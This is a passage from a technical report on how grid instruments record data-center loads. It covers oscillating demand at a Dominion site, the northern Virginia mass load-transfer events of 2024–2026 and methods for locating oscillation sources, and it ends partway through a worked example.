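The United States does not yet have a recording standard for data centers. For solar, wind and battery plants, a NERC standard calls for at least 64 samples per cycle. A draft NERC standard for computational loads draws on that standard and would require their owners to monitor disturbances, according to slides from an ERCOT working group (2026). PSEG Long Island already requires a fault recorder, a slower recorder for longer events and a power-quality meter at each large load. It also requires its own new type of protective relay, which continuously monitors for excessive repeated swings in power.

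Few recordings from real AI sites are public. When an engineer at Chatterjee's March 2026 webinar asked for waveforms from actual training, another participant replied that very few came from working facilities rather than test rigs.

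## What a year of phasor data showed at one data center

Most published recordings of data centers' power use cover a single grid fault. Of the 19 sets of field observations that Cheerla (2026) lists in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, only one follows a single site for a year. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) describes how that record came out of an investigation at Dominion Energy. The company's engineers were trying to explain what looked like grid instability in July 2025, and found that a data center's demand had been rising and falling in regular cycles since the site opened.

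### An outage and an overload alarm

The data center is rated at 100 MW and draws power from a 230 kV substation, labeled H in the paper. The surrounding area has no power plants and normally receives power by two routes. At about 18:05 on the day of the event, a line on one route went out of service, leaving a single line to carry the whole area's load. Power on that line swung by 10–15 MW, and the control room received alarms that the line had reached 90% of its thermal limit. The alarms came and went because SCADA took readings too slowly to follow the swings.

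Operators initially linked the swings to the outage, a reasonable guess because losing a line makes local voltage more sensitive to changes in load. Power-electronic controls that work well on a strong grid can then become unstable, as Dominion had already seen at another group of data centers.

The engineers checked this using phasor data from fault recorders at four substations. The recorders produced 60 phasors a second, which the engineers reduced to 30 for the long-term analysis.

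### Tracing the swings to one load

They began with the spectrum of the power on the overloaded line, which shows how strong the variation is at each frequency. After the outage, the spectrum had new peaks at 0.4 Hz and at its harmonics, the whole-number multiples 0.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz and so on. A 0.4 Hz cycle lasts 2.5 seconds.

Harmonics appear when a repeating signal is not a smooth wave. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, give their size for a load that switches between two levels:

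A_h = (4P_f / hπ) |sin(hπD)|

Here h is the harmonic number, P_f is half the difference between the two levels, and D is the share of each cycle that the load spends at the higher level. For a 12 MW difference and D = 0.7, the amplitudes are 6.2 MW at 0.4 Hz, 3.6 MW at 0.8 Hz and 0.8 MW at 1.2 Hz. If the load spends equal time at each level, the second harmonic, at 0.8 Hz, disappears. The Dominion load had a clear second harmonic, so it probably spent more time at one level than the other.

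The swings were mostly in active power, whereas earlier control problems on Dominion's grid had often involved voltage and reactive power. Mishra and colleagues compared the swings on different lines and found strong swings on Load 2, one of the data center's two supplies, but none on the other, Load 1. The two supplies normally share the site's demand equally, but the site had temporarily moved demand from Load 1 to Load 2 that month. The relative timing of the voltage and power swings confirmed that Load 2 was the source. A later section explains this type of method.

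### Reading a spectrogram

The engineers had found the source of the swings but still did not know whether the outage had started them. A spectrum covers one period of time, so comparing one from before the outage with one from after could mislead if the load happened to be quiet during the earlier period. They needed to see how the spectrum changed over the whole day.

A spectrogram shows how the frequencies in a record change over time. Software divides the record into short windows, calculates a spectrum for each and places the results side by side. Time usually runs along the horizontal axis and frequency up the vertical axis, and color shows the strength of the variation. A steady cycle appears as a horizontal line, with fainter parallel lines for its harmonics. If the cycle slows, the line slopes downward. A sudden disturbance such as a fault contains many frequencies, so it appears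 as a vertical streak.

A window of T seconds can separate frequencies about 1/T apart, so a ten-second window can only just distinguish 0.4 Hz from 0.5 Hz. A five-minute window can separate frequencies 0.003 Hz apart, but it blurs together everything that happens within those five minutes.

*Identifying Oscillations Injected by Inverter-Based Solar Energy Sources* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example from a solar plant on Dominion's grid. A spectrogram shows an 8 Hz oscillation that begins at sunrise and ends at sunset, which suggested that the plant's equipment was the source. The oscillation also appeared in voltage measurements at 25 substations.

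For July 2025, the 24-hour spectrogram of the overloaded line changed at the time of the outage, but the same frequencies were already present earlier in the day. The spectrogram of Load 2 did not change when the line went out. The load's cycling had paused shortly before the outage because of some change inside the site, so the outage appeared to have started the swings.

The outage had only redirected the power swings. For example, if each of two routes had carried half of a 12 MW swing, the swing on the remaining line would have risen from 6 MW to 12 MW. Beyond that line, the swing spread across many transformers and lines, and the nearest power plant showed no noticeable response. An alarm based on total variation between 0 and 8 Hz would probably still have reported an instability, because the variation on the line did increase.

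### The record since June 2024

To check whether the July pattern was typical of the site, the engineers examined about a year of Load 2's data, starting in June 2024, when the load first received power. Processing that much data at 30 readings a second was impractical, so they used lower-resolution averages and looked only at frequencies below about 1 Hz. They also substituted current magnitude for active power, which works well when the voltage is nearly constant.

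The year-long spectrogram contains several distinct patterns, each lasting at least several days.

| Main frequency | Length of one cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 Hz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again |
| 0.2 Hz | 5 seconds | The most common pattern; its frequency drifted in December 2024 but was steady in 2025 |
| 0.4 Hz | 2.5 seconds | First appeared almost a year after the site received power, and was present during the July 2025 outage |

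Mishra and colleagues are unsure whether the drifting and steady 0.2 Hz patterns have the same cause. They also suggest that the 0.4 Hz pattern may be temporary. An engineer who studied only the day of the outage would have taken the 0.4 Hz pattern for the site's normal behavior.

Averaged data may show false frequencies. If each reading were a half-second average, for example, a 1.3 Hz swing would appear at 0.7 Hz with 44% of its original size. The paper's 24-hour spectrograms of the site's total power on selected days also show the same three frequencies. Full-rate data from the summer of 2024 could rule out aliasing for the 0.7 Hz pattern.

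### What the site might have been computing

The data show that the load's active power followed a repeating cycle, that the cycle did not depend on the outage, and that its frequency changed several times in a year. What the site was computing cannot be determined from these data. The paper's introduction mentions AI training as a known cause of load swings, but the paper calls the pattern at this site only a "load duty cycle" and does not name a workload. Cheerla goes further than the evidence by calling it workload duty cycling in a passage about AI training.

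Training could plausibly explain all three patterns because they fall within the 0.1–1 Hz range given earlier for training iterations. The size of the swings is also plausible, since a job that draws about 33–50 MW would produce 10–15 MW swings if its power dipped by 30% in each iteration, as Ko and Zhu assume.

Even if the site was training models, the three patterns may not come from three training runs, because the iteration frequency can change within a run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its largest language model at the time, describes starting with batches of 4 million tokens and doubling them to 8 million and then 16 million. Later in training, Meta also lengthened the text sequences in six stages. According to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), most recent models change batch size during training, usually in steps.

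Suppose a job takes 2.5 seconds per iteration and spends 70% of that time computing. Doubling the batch on the same hardware would roughly double the computing time, from 1.75 to 3.5 seconds. If communication still took 0.75 seconds, the iteration would last 4.25 seconds and the frequency would fall from 0.4 to 0.24 Hz. One run could therefore produce two very different lines on a spectrogram, although a single doubling does not explain why the 0.2 Hz pattern came first at Dominion's site.

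Several runs with similar models and hardware could have nearly the same iteration frequency, so a line that continues for weeks may cover more than one run. Moving demand between the site's two supplies could also make a pattern appear in or disappear from Load 2's record, even if the computing didn't change.

### What job logs would have to show

The data center's job logs could test whether the patterns were separate training runs. The software that assigns work to the computers, called a scheduler, normally records when each job starts and ends and which machines it uses. The training software can record how long each iteration takes. To support the separate-runs explanation, these logs would have to show:

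- a training job on machines that Load 2 supplied, with iterations of about 1.4, 2.5 or 5 seconds at the times when the matching frequency appeared
- enough accelerators to produce the swing; for example, 30,000 accelerators that each drop by 0.4 kW would produce 12 MW
- the end of one run and the start of a different one when the frequency changed.

For the last point, an investigator would need to know which checkpoint each job started from as well as its job number, because a run that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint may get a new number in the scheduler. If the new job continued the old model with a larger batch, the change in frequency happened within one run.

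Crashes could help show whether the 0.4 Hz line comes from a training job. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or almost nine a day, and reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. The average crash therefore interrupted useful training for less than about 17 minutes. A year-long spectrogram would probably blur gaps that short, but a daily one with windows of a minute or two could show many of them. If dozens of gaps in the line matched interruptions in one job's log, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence.

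To match changes in load to computing jobs, the clocks in the two records would first have to agree. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses scheduler logs and GPU power readings, taken ten times a second, from an MIT computing cluster. The power data used US Eastern time and the scheduler used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so the two records were five hours apart for part of the year. The mismatch became clear only from comparing job start and end times with the power data. At Dominion's site, a similar error could lead to a change in load being matched to the wrong job.

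Dominion published no such logs. Mishra and colleagues write that talking to data-center customers is valuable but does not scale, and they see measurements as a way to make those conversations more specific.

### The 14.7 Hz oscillation of June 2022

Operators suspected instability because of an earlier case in a different part of Dominion's grid, where a group of data centers connects at 115 kV. Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) analyze that case in *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center*. Staff at three substations noticed flickering one summer night. The oscillation had begun after four generators at a nearby hydroelectric plant shut down at 2:05 a.m. It lasted about two hours and stopped shortly after operators changed the setting of a device that regulates voltage.

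The phasor data was stored at 30 readings a second, and at that rate oscillations at 14.7 Hz and 15.3 Hz look the same. A fault recorder had captured six minutes of the waveform as the oscillation began, and the recording confirmed that the frequency was 14.7 Hz.

The engineers used another disturbance to find the cause. Voltage in the area dipped briefly once a second, and for about ten seconds in every minute the dips became deeper. Each deep dip set off a short 10–11 Hz oscillation that died away. In several episodes, these oscillations took longer and longer to die away until the system became unstable. The oscillation's frequency then jumped to about 14.7 Hz, and its amplitude became steady, probably because the equipment's controls had reached their limits. The data center's owner confirmed that the input stage of its UPS units was responsible.

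| | Cycling found in 2025 | Oscillation of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main frequency | 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7 Hz | 14.6–14.8 Hz |
| Mainly affected | Active power | Reactive power |
| Effect of grid conditions | The load's cycle did not change when a line went out | A nearby line outage made the equipment less stable |
| Duration | At least several days per pattern | Seconds to about two hours |
| Cause | The site's own demand; activity unknown | UPS controls, confirmed by the owner |

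Unlike the 2022 control problem, the firmware fault at the Texas cryptocurrency mine caused large swings in active power.

### Periodic signals from other sources

A low frequency does not prove that computing is the cause either, because solar plants can also produce slow oscillations. *Synchrophasor data driven investigation of real world unstable controller dynamics* (2026), also from Dominion, describes a solar plant whose reactive power switched up and down at 0.05 Hz, in nearly a square wave, because of delays in its controller. At another solar plant, an oscillation alarm lasted about 40 minutes at sunset. *Dynamic Performance Analysis of an Inverter-Based PV Plant during Sunrises and Sunsets* (Pudasaini, Vanfretti and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 0.07 Hz cycle. When output fell below 1 MW, the plant switched off its voltage control, and its 42 inverters kept adjusting reactive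 power in response to unreliable measurements.

Computer hardware can produce slow power cycles. Kimpson and colleagues found a component at 0.31–0.45 Hz in the power of a single NVIDIA A100, which they attribute to the card's power management. That range includes Dominion's 0.4 Hz pattern, but power management is an unlikely source of a 10 MW swing because Kimpson and colleagues expect the cycles of separate cards to be out of step and largely cancel out. They also note that processing large batches of inference requests could produce a cycle like that of training.

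The voltage dips in the 2022 data are another example. They came exactly once a second and deepened exactly once a minute, which suggests a timer. Their 1 Hz frequency and strong harmonics are also common in AI training, but the length of a training iteration tends to drift. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a data center's duty cycle could explain the deeper dips, but they do not identify the source.

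## When data centers leave the grid together

The oscillations described so far each came from one site or a small group of sites, but a single fault can make dozens of data centers react at nearly the same time. This happened in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024, February 17, 2025, and July 22, 2026, when a high-voltage line failed and many data centers switched to backup power. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts the lost load at about 1,500 MW in each of the first two events and about 3,800 MW in the third, the largest that PJM has experienced. Records of these load transfers show a lot about the sites' size and backup systems but almost nothing about their computing.

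### Six faults in 82 seconds

Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning or a branch touching a wire. Circuit breakers therefore open to stop the current and then automatically close again, which is called reclosing. If the fault is still there, nearby customers get another voltage dip and the breakers open again.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent fault. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the line's controls tried to reconnect it three times from each end. Both ends closed together the first time and separately after that, which made six faults in 82 seconds, including the original. Each lasted 42–66 milliseconds, about two and a half to four grid cycles. During the faults,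 voltage in the affected area fell to 25–40% of normal.

Load in the area dropped by about 1,500 MW, all of it at data centers. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of them. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), a set of NERC slides, reports losses of 2 to 85 MW at each of about 60 load points behind 25 to 30 substations. The average loss was therefore about 25 MW.

With less load, power plants were producing more power than customers were using, so the grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz. It took about four minutes to return to 60 Hz. Voltage peaked at 107% of normal because less power was flowing through the lines. Operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which are used to raise voltage when load is heavy.

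About 1,260 MW of the load dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. That dip lasted 58 milliseconds, compared with 66 for the second, and was not obviously worse than the others.

### How the loads recovered

The way each site's load recovered gave investigators a clue to its backup equipment. NERC describes three common patterns:

- In a static UPS, batteries supply the computers during a dip, and the load returns to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Some data centers use central units of 2–5 MW, and others use units of 3–4 kW in each rack. In both designs, the site's grid power drops briefly at each dip.
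- In a rotary UPS, a flywheel keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand, so grid power drops once and stays down.
- Some sites with static UPS units also have a control that counts dips. It typically moves the site to backup power after three dips within a minute, and the site stays there until staff reconnect it. Grid power recovers after the first two dips but not after the third.

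Most of the load lost in July 2024 followed the third pattern, but the investigators did not know at first that such controls existed. Static UPS units should have returned the load quickly, and Bauer's slides show that the investigators were puzzled when they didn't. The Data Center Coalition, an industry association, explained on a call that sites lock themselves out after a certain number of disturbances, which Bauer calls "3 strikes, you're out."

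The timing of the dips fits this explanation. The first three came within 16 seconds, so they would have triggered any control set to act on three dips within a minute. Later groups of three were slightly too spread out to trigger it, because the third and fifth dips were 60.4 seconds apart, as were the fourth and sixth. If the utility had delayed the last four reclosing attempts by 45 seconds, no three dips would have occurred within a minute of each other. NERC advises grid operators to consider sensitive loads when they set reclosing times.

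The recordings alone could not have proved this explanation, because a drop in load at the third dip shows when a site left the grid but not which device disconnected it. *Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible causes, including failures in cooling equipment, poor coordination between power supplies, and protective devices inside the building. Some of these act several seconds after a fault. A substation reading may also combine buildings with different backup systems, so a partial drop at the first dip and another at the third could come from two different systems.

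The Coalition also told NERC that data-center designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry guideline on the voltage dips that computer equipment should tolerate. These include a complete loss of voltage for up to 20 milliseconds and a drop to 70% of normal for up to half a second. The July 2024 dips were outside these limits, so a site could follow the guideline and still need its UPS.

### The 2025 event

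Much less is public about the February 17, 2025 event. *A New Threat to Power Grids*, a *Wall Street Journal* article (Blunt and Hiller, 2026), reports that roughly 40 data centers switched to backup power when a high-voltage line malfunctioned, and puts the loss at less than 2,000 MW. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW for the second of two northern Virginia events. Neither PJM's summary nor the newspaper article includes the times of the dips or the shape of the recovery, so they do not show whether dip-counting controls were responsible again.

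Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at PJM, told the newspaper that the loss had caused concern but not an emergency. He was more worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW. PJM had a loss within that range less than five months after the article appeared.

Other grids have had similar events. NERC describes multiple unexpected losses of more than 1,000 MW of large loads, most of them in 2024 or 2025. Slides from CIGRE USNC (2025) list a loss of about 1,500 MW in Texas and three events in Ireland, the largest involving 321 MW of data-center load. The effect of a loss depends on the size of the grid. According to Blunt and Hiller, ERCOT estimates that losing more than about 2,600 MW at once would put the Texas grid at risk of failure.

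### The same reclosing sequence in 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on a 230 kV line near Dominion's Round Table substation. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's account and Dominion's preliminary findings. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, and Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September. The line's protection worked as designed, clearing each fault within two to three cycles.

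Dominion's timeline implies that there were again six faults. The table compares their timing with that of the 2024 faults.

| Fault | Length of the dip in 2024 | Time after the first fault, 2024 | Time after the first fault, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 s | 0 s |
| 2 | 66 ms | 0.5 s | Almost immediate |
| 3 | 58 ms | 15.9 s | 16 s |
| 4 | 50 ms | 21.3 s | 21 s |
| 5 | 66 ms | 76.2 s | 76 s |
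| 6 | 59 ms | 81.7 s | 81 s |

The two sequences match to within a second. A control that counted three dips in a minute would therefore also have moved its site to backup power at the third fault in 2026, if the dips there were deep enough. Dominion reports that the first loss of load, 2,970 MW, came eight seconds after the third fault and three seconds after the fourth. That timing is consistent with dip-counting controls, but neither Dominion nor PJM has identified them as the cause. Wharton says only that the transfer was probably due to the sites' voltage ride-through, their ability to stay on the grid during a voltage disturbance.

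A second loss of 1,099 MW followed 67 seconds after the first. PJM Inside Lines attributes it to voltage that rose too high when the first group of data centers left. But the second loss came ten seconds after the sixth fault, so some sites' controls may have allowed more dips over a longer period. The owners' settings would show which explanation is right.

Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Some capacitor banks switched off automatically because of the high voltage, and operators took further action to lower it. By 7:59:55, Dominion had also connected two reactors, which lower voltage. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes, much sooner than most of the load lost in 2024.

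Dominion also found that one data center fed current back into the fault during three of the attempts, so power can briefly flow out of a site that normally only consumes it.

### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the July 2026 loss range from about 3,000 to more than 4,000 MW. Ting Labs, a company with a network of 1.4 million power-quality sensors, and Henry's *Large Load Risk* both give roughly 3,000 MW. Wharton's presentation contains the data behind three higher totals but does not reconcile them.

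| Total | How it was calculated |
|---|---|
| About 3,000 MW | Close to the first loss alone (2,970 MW) |
| About 3,800 MW | Fall in PJM's total load, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW (3,779 MW) |
| 3,869 MW | Fall in the Dominion zone's load, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | Sum of the two losses that Dominion lists (2,970 + 1,099 MW) |

Adding the two losses overstates the net drop in the zone's load if some of the load returned between them. For example, if 200 MW from the first group had come back before the second group left, the losses would total 4,069 MW but the zone's load would have fallen by only 3,869 MW.

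PJM's total covers 13 states, so increases in demand elsewhere could have hidden part of the loss. The PJM and Dominion figures differ by 90 MW, less than 0.1% of PJM's load. The generation and power-flow readings behind PJM's total may also have been taken at different times. This matters little in a steady hour, but here the flows to PJM's neighbors changed by about 3,200 MW in 30 seconds.

The times are harder to reconcile. PJM's load reached its lowest reading at 7:56:45, 55 seconds before Dominion's time for the second loss. If both times are correct, PJM's load had already fallen by 3,779 MW when Dominion had recorded a loss of only 2,970 MW. Ting Labs' sensors and Dominion's timeline both put the start of the event at 7:56:09, so the problem is more likely to be in the timing of the load readings or in how Dominion divided the loss into two stages.

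Frequency gives a rough independent check on the size of the loss. In 2024, it rose by 0.047 Hz when 1,260 MW left at the third dip, out of about 1,500 MW in total. At the same ratio, a rise of 0.092 Hz corresponds to a loss of about 2,500–2,900 MW. That is closer to Dominion's first loss than to the total, which suggests that generators had begun to respond before the second group left. The estimate assumes that frequency started at 60 Hz in both events and that generators responded in the same way.

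### One event on five instruments

How the July 2026 event appears in the data depends on how often an instrument takes readings. A loss of 3,869 MW for at most half an hour lowers the zone's average load over a full hour by at most about 1,935 MW, or 11% of the load before the event. But public data use clock hours, and this event began four minutes before 8 a.m., so the drop would be split between two hourly averages. The 7–8 a.m. average would fall by at most about 260 MW and the 8–9 a.m. average by at most about 1,680 MW.

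Hourly data also make the 2024 and 2026 events look closer in size than they were. The 1,260 MW that dropped in 2024 stayed off for hours, so it would lower the average for a full hour by that amount. That is three-quarters of the largest effect the 2026 event could have had on an hourly average, although the 2026 loss was about three times as large.

Suppose a steady 50 MW data center left the grid at 7:56:33 and returned at 8:20. Its interval revenue meter, which would normally record 12.5 MWh every 15 minutes, would record 9.6, 0 and 8.3 MWh in three consecutive intervals. If the site had instead used its batteries for one second at each of the six dips, it would have drawn only 0.08 MWh less from the grid, under 1% of a normal reading.

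The table compares the five types of record for this event.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public hourly data | Lower demand across the zone, mainly from 8 to 9 a.m. | The two losses, the individual sites and the faults |
| Interval revenue meter | Which customers left and roughly how long they were gone | The order in which they left, and brief transfers to batteries |
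| SCADA | The two losses, the breaker operations and the return of load | Most of the voltage dips |
| PMU | The rise in frequency, and each dip to within a few hundredths of a second | The exact depth and length of the shortest dips |
| Point-on-wave recorder | The start, end and shape of each dip on each phase | The reason a site's controls switched it to backup power |

The six dips in 2024 lasted 341 milliseconds in total, so a SCADA system that reads voltage every four seconds would have had about a one-in-12 chance of recording any of them.

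A PMU that reports 30 times a second would produce one or two reports during each dip. Even with the short window of a P-class filter, it might not capture the full depth of a 42-millisecond dip. An M-class filter would make the dip look longer and shallower. A waveform recorder taking 960 samples a second would take about 40 samples during the same dip, enough to determine how long it lasted and which phases it affected.

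ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* calls for high-resolution meters at each facility, not just on the feeders, which may serve several customers.

Ting Labs' sensors, which are separate from the utility's instruments, also recorded part of the event. They measured voltage dips in northern Virginia and Maryland, followed by higher voltage after the load disconnected, and a rise in frequency across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronized grid that covers most of eastern North America. An outside observer with a few such sensors could estimate when a large loss of load occurred and how big it was, but would need local measurements to identify the sites.

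### What investigators can learn about a site

The size of the drop at a load point is a minimum for the power it was drawing just before the transfer, because part of the site may have stayed connected. Such drops could help an investigator find large data centers in a utility's records even if the account names do not identify them. But other customers can look similar. NERC notes that cryptocurrency mines and oil and gas facilities have also dropped off the grid after faults. According to the CIGRE USNC slides, miners typically have no UPS or backup generation, so a mine that disconnects probably stops computing, while a data center can continue.

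The drops also show where data centers are concentrated. In 2026, load left the grid in two areas of northern Virginia, Loudoun County and Prince William County, whose data centers have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. The total loss equaled 60% of their combined maximums. The share of data-center load that left was probably higher, because the two areas do not reach their maximums at the same time.

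If several load points leave the grid at the same voltage dip and return in the same way, they probably have similar equipment or settings. They may also have the same owner, which could help an investigator group separate accounts into one campus. Matching behavior alone is weak evidence of common ownership, since unrelated companies can buy the same UPS and use its default settings.

Regulation is starting to cover such settings. In *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*, Egan and Choi (2026) report that Dominion requires large electronic loads to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each. They propose that computational loads across PJM return to more than 90% of their pre-dip power within two seconds after voltage recovers. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reports that PJM and NERC sent separate proposals to the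 federal energy regulator in November 2026, but NERC's minimum ride-through requirements are not expected until 2027.

A load transfer also shows that a site can keep running without the grid, at least for a while. The billing meter misses the energy used during that time, but a short transfer hardly affects an estimate of computation over several months. For the 150 MW site in the earlier 90-day example, half an hour on backup power would leave 75 MWh out of 324,000 MWh unmetered. Far more would go unmetered if a site ran on its own generators for weeks.

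None of these records shows what the computers were doing. The UPS reacts to voltage, so a training cluster and a bank's web servers with the same equipment and settings would leave the grid at the same dip. Dominion says the two northern Virginia areas handle 70% of the world's internet traffic, which suggests that much of the lost load was ordinary cloud computing, but the recordings cannot confirm this. PMU data from the minutes before the fault might show the regular power swings of a training run at one of the sites, but so could data from any other day when the run was active.

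## Finding which load drives an oscillation

When a data center disconnects from the grid, the drop in load appears at its own substation. A power oscillation, however, spreads through the network, and instruments hundreds of miles away may record it, sometimes with a larger amplitude than at its source. To trace an oscillation to one load, engineers compare its timing in different measurements as well as its amplitude. They developed these methods mainly to find faulty generators, so most evidence of how well they work comes from power plants and simulations.

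### Forced oscillations, natural oscillations and resonance

The generators on a grid behave somewhat like weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, groups of them speed up and slow down against each other at natural frequencies. Each of these patterns is called a mode, and its damping ratio, ζ, determines how quickly the swing dies away. Follum, in *Statistical Evaluation of New Estimators used in Forced Oscillation Source Localization*, uses a model of the western North American grid with main modes at 0.22, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.73 Hz and damping ratios of 5–7%. A swing in the 0.37 Hz mode, which has 5% damping, shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 20 seconds.

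A forced oscillation occurs at the frequency of its source and lasts as long as the source keeps driving it. *IEEE/NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest* (Follum, Maslennikov and Farantatos, 2021) describes how a faulty control input at a Florida power plant made the whole Eastern Interconnection oscillate for about 18 minutes in January 2019, until the operator took the unit out of service. A training cluster could drive the same kind of oscillation even with all its equipment working normally.

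Natural oscillations can also persist if damping is poor. Slides from NASPI (2020), an industry group for phasor measurement, give two causes. One is badly tuned generator controls, which engineers can fix once they find the generator. The other is a large flow of power over a weak network, in which case the remedy is to reduce the flow.

When a forced oscillation has nearly the same frequency as a mode, the result is resonance. For a single mode, the grid's response is larger than its response to a very slow change by a factor of

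1 / √[(1 − r²)² + (2ζr)²]

where r is the load's frequency divided by the mode's. With 5% damping, the factor is 10 when the frequencies match and 2.7 when the load is 20% slower. All four modes in Follum's model fall within the 0.1–1 Hz range of training iterations. Harmonics can also excite a mode, as Krajacic and colleagues point out, so a load that cycles at 0.21 Hz could excite the 0.62 Hz mode through its third harmonic.

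Resonance can make a power swing larger elsewhere than at its source, so the size of a swing is a poor guide to where it started. In November 2005, a faulty valve at a power plant in Alberta caused a 20 MW swing at a frequency that matched a 0.27 Hz mode of the grid. Power on the lines between California and Oregon, 1,100 miles away, swung by 200 MW (Maslennikov, Luo and colleagues, 2017, *Online Oscillation Management at ISO New England*). In a simulation, one generator drives an oscillation at 0.86 Hz, and the swing elsewhere reaches 275% of its size at the source (Maslennikov and Litvinov, 2017, *Oscillation Source Locating Tool at ISO New England*).

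In 9 of the 13 simulated cases for a 2021 contest to locate oscillation sources, the largest power swing was not at the source. The organizers searched more than 1,000 simulations for cases that would defeat simple methods (Wang and Maslennikov, 2021, *IEEE-NASPI Oscillation Source Location Contest*), so this proportion is probably higher than on a real grid.

### Detecting an oscillation

Before looking for a source, an operator has to confirm that an oscillation exists and identify which measurements contain it. The operator can look for peaks in the spectrum of power or frequency, or filter a signal to a chosen frequency band and raise an alarm if the remaining energy exceeds a limit. For a sinusoidal swing of 15 MW on either side of the average, the root-mean-square value in the band is 10.6 MW.

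Coherence measures whether two signals share the same oscillation:

C(f) = |S_xy(f)|² / [S_xx(f) S_yy(f)]

S_xy is the cross-spectrum of the two signals, and S_xx and S_yy are their individual spectra, all averaged over several windows of data. The coherence C is 1 if the signals keep a constant relationship at a given frequency and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With ten separate windows, C exceeds 0.28 about one time in 20 for unrelated noise. High coherence between two data centers could mean that they are running the same job, that one is responding to the other, or that both are responding to a distant generator.

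GE Vernova sells software that combines these approaches. *Synchrophasor-Based Monitoring, Analysis & Mitigation of Large Data Centre Load Impacts* (Khan, Vadivel and Ashton, 2026) describes separate alarms for each frequency band at a data center's grid connection and a correlation step that groups signals from the same oscillation.

### The dissipating energy flow method

The most widely tested location method, dissipating energy flow (DEF), follows a quantity that the source of an oscillation supplies and the rest of the grid absorbs. Chevalier, Vorobev and colleagues (2018), in *Using Passivity Theory to Interpret the Dissipating Energy Flow Method*, start from the integral

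W = ∫ Im(I* dV)

where V and I are the voltage and current phasors and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. If the voltage has magnitude V and angle θ, then I* = (P + jQ)/(Ve^(jθ)) and the change in the voltage phasor is e^(jθ)(dV + jV dθ). Multiplying these gives (P + jQ)(dV/V + j dθ), whose imaginary part is P dθ + Q dV/V. Only the oscillation matters, so engineers replace each quantity with its deviation from the steady value:

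W = ∫ ΔP dΔθ + ∫ ΔQ d(Δ ln V)

The angle changes at a rate of 2πΔf, where Δf is the frequency deviation, so the active-power term can also be written as ∫ 2πΔP Δf dt. W is measured here in MW-radians and is not energy in the ordinary sense.

Three idealized components show why it points to the source:

- On a line without resistance, ΔP = K(Δθ₁ − Δθ₂), where K is a constant. The difference between the W entering one end and leaving the other depends only on (Δθ₁ − Δθ₂)², which returns to its starting value each cycle. The line therefore passes W on without adding or removing any.
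- A generator with inertia M and damping D follows M dΔω/dt = −ΔP − DΔω, where Δω = 2πΔf. Over a full cycle, the W that it sends out is −D∫Δω² dt. This is always negative, so the generator absorbs W.
- A load with constant active and reactive power has ΔP = ΔQ = 0 and contributes nothing.

The total must balance, so whatever drives the oscillation has to supply the W that the generators absorb.

This section treats power flowing from a site or line end into the rest of the grid as positive, so W rises steadily at a source and falls at an element that absorbs oscillation energy. *Location Method for Forced Oscillation Sources Caused by Synchronous Generators* (2021) gives the same rule for a line from bus i to bus j with power measured at i. If W rises, the source is behind i, and if it falls, the source is behind j or on the line. A billing meter normally counts power into the customer's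 site as positive, which reverses the sign. Chevalier and colleagues also use this convention.

New England's grid operator selects a period with a strong oscillation, filters out frequencies more than 10% above or below that of the oscillation, discards the ends of the period and fits a straight line to W. The slope of that line is the DEF coefficient.

### An example with two loads and one line

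Suppose data center A connects to bus 1 of a small grid, and a single line joins bus 1 to bus 2. Data center B and the generators connect to bus 2. A is training a model, and its demand swings smoothly by 15 MW above and below its average at 0.5 Hz. B has a 150 MW battery that helps stabilize the grid by drawing more power when frequency rises. Reactive power is constant.

The generators slow down and speed up as A's demand changes. Suppose that frequency at bus 2 swings by 0.02 Hz and peaks a third of a cycle (120°) before A's demand. B's battery responds with a swing of 1 MW in step with frequency. With only active power involved, the average slope of W is

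DE = π A_P A_f cos φ

where A_P and A_f are the sizes of the power and frequency swings and φ is the angle between them.

| Measuring point and positive direction | Power swing | φ | DE (MW-radians per second) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1, from A into the line | 15 MW | About 60° | +0.47 | The source is on A's side |
| Bus 2, into the line toward A | 15 MW | 120° | −0.47 | The source is across the line |
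| B's delivery point, from B into the grid | 1 MW | 180° | −0.06 | B absorbs W |
| Generators, into bus 2 | 14.5 MW | 117° | −0.41 | The generators absorb the rest |

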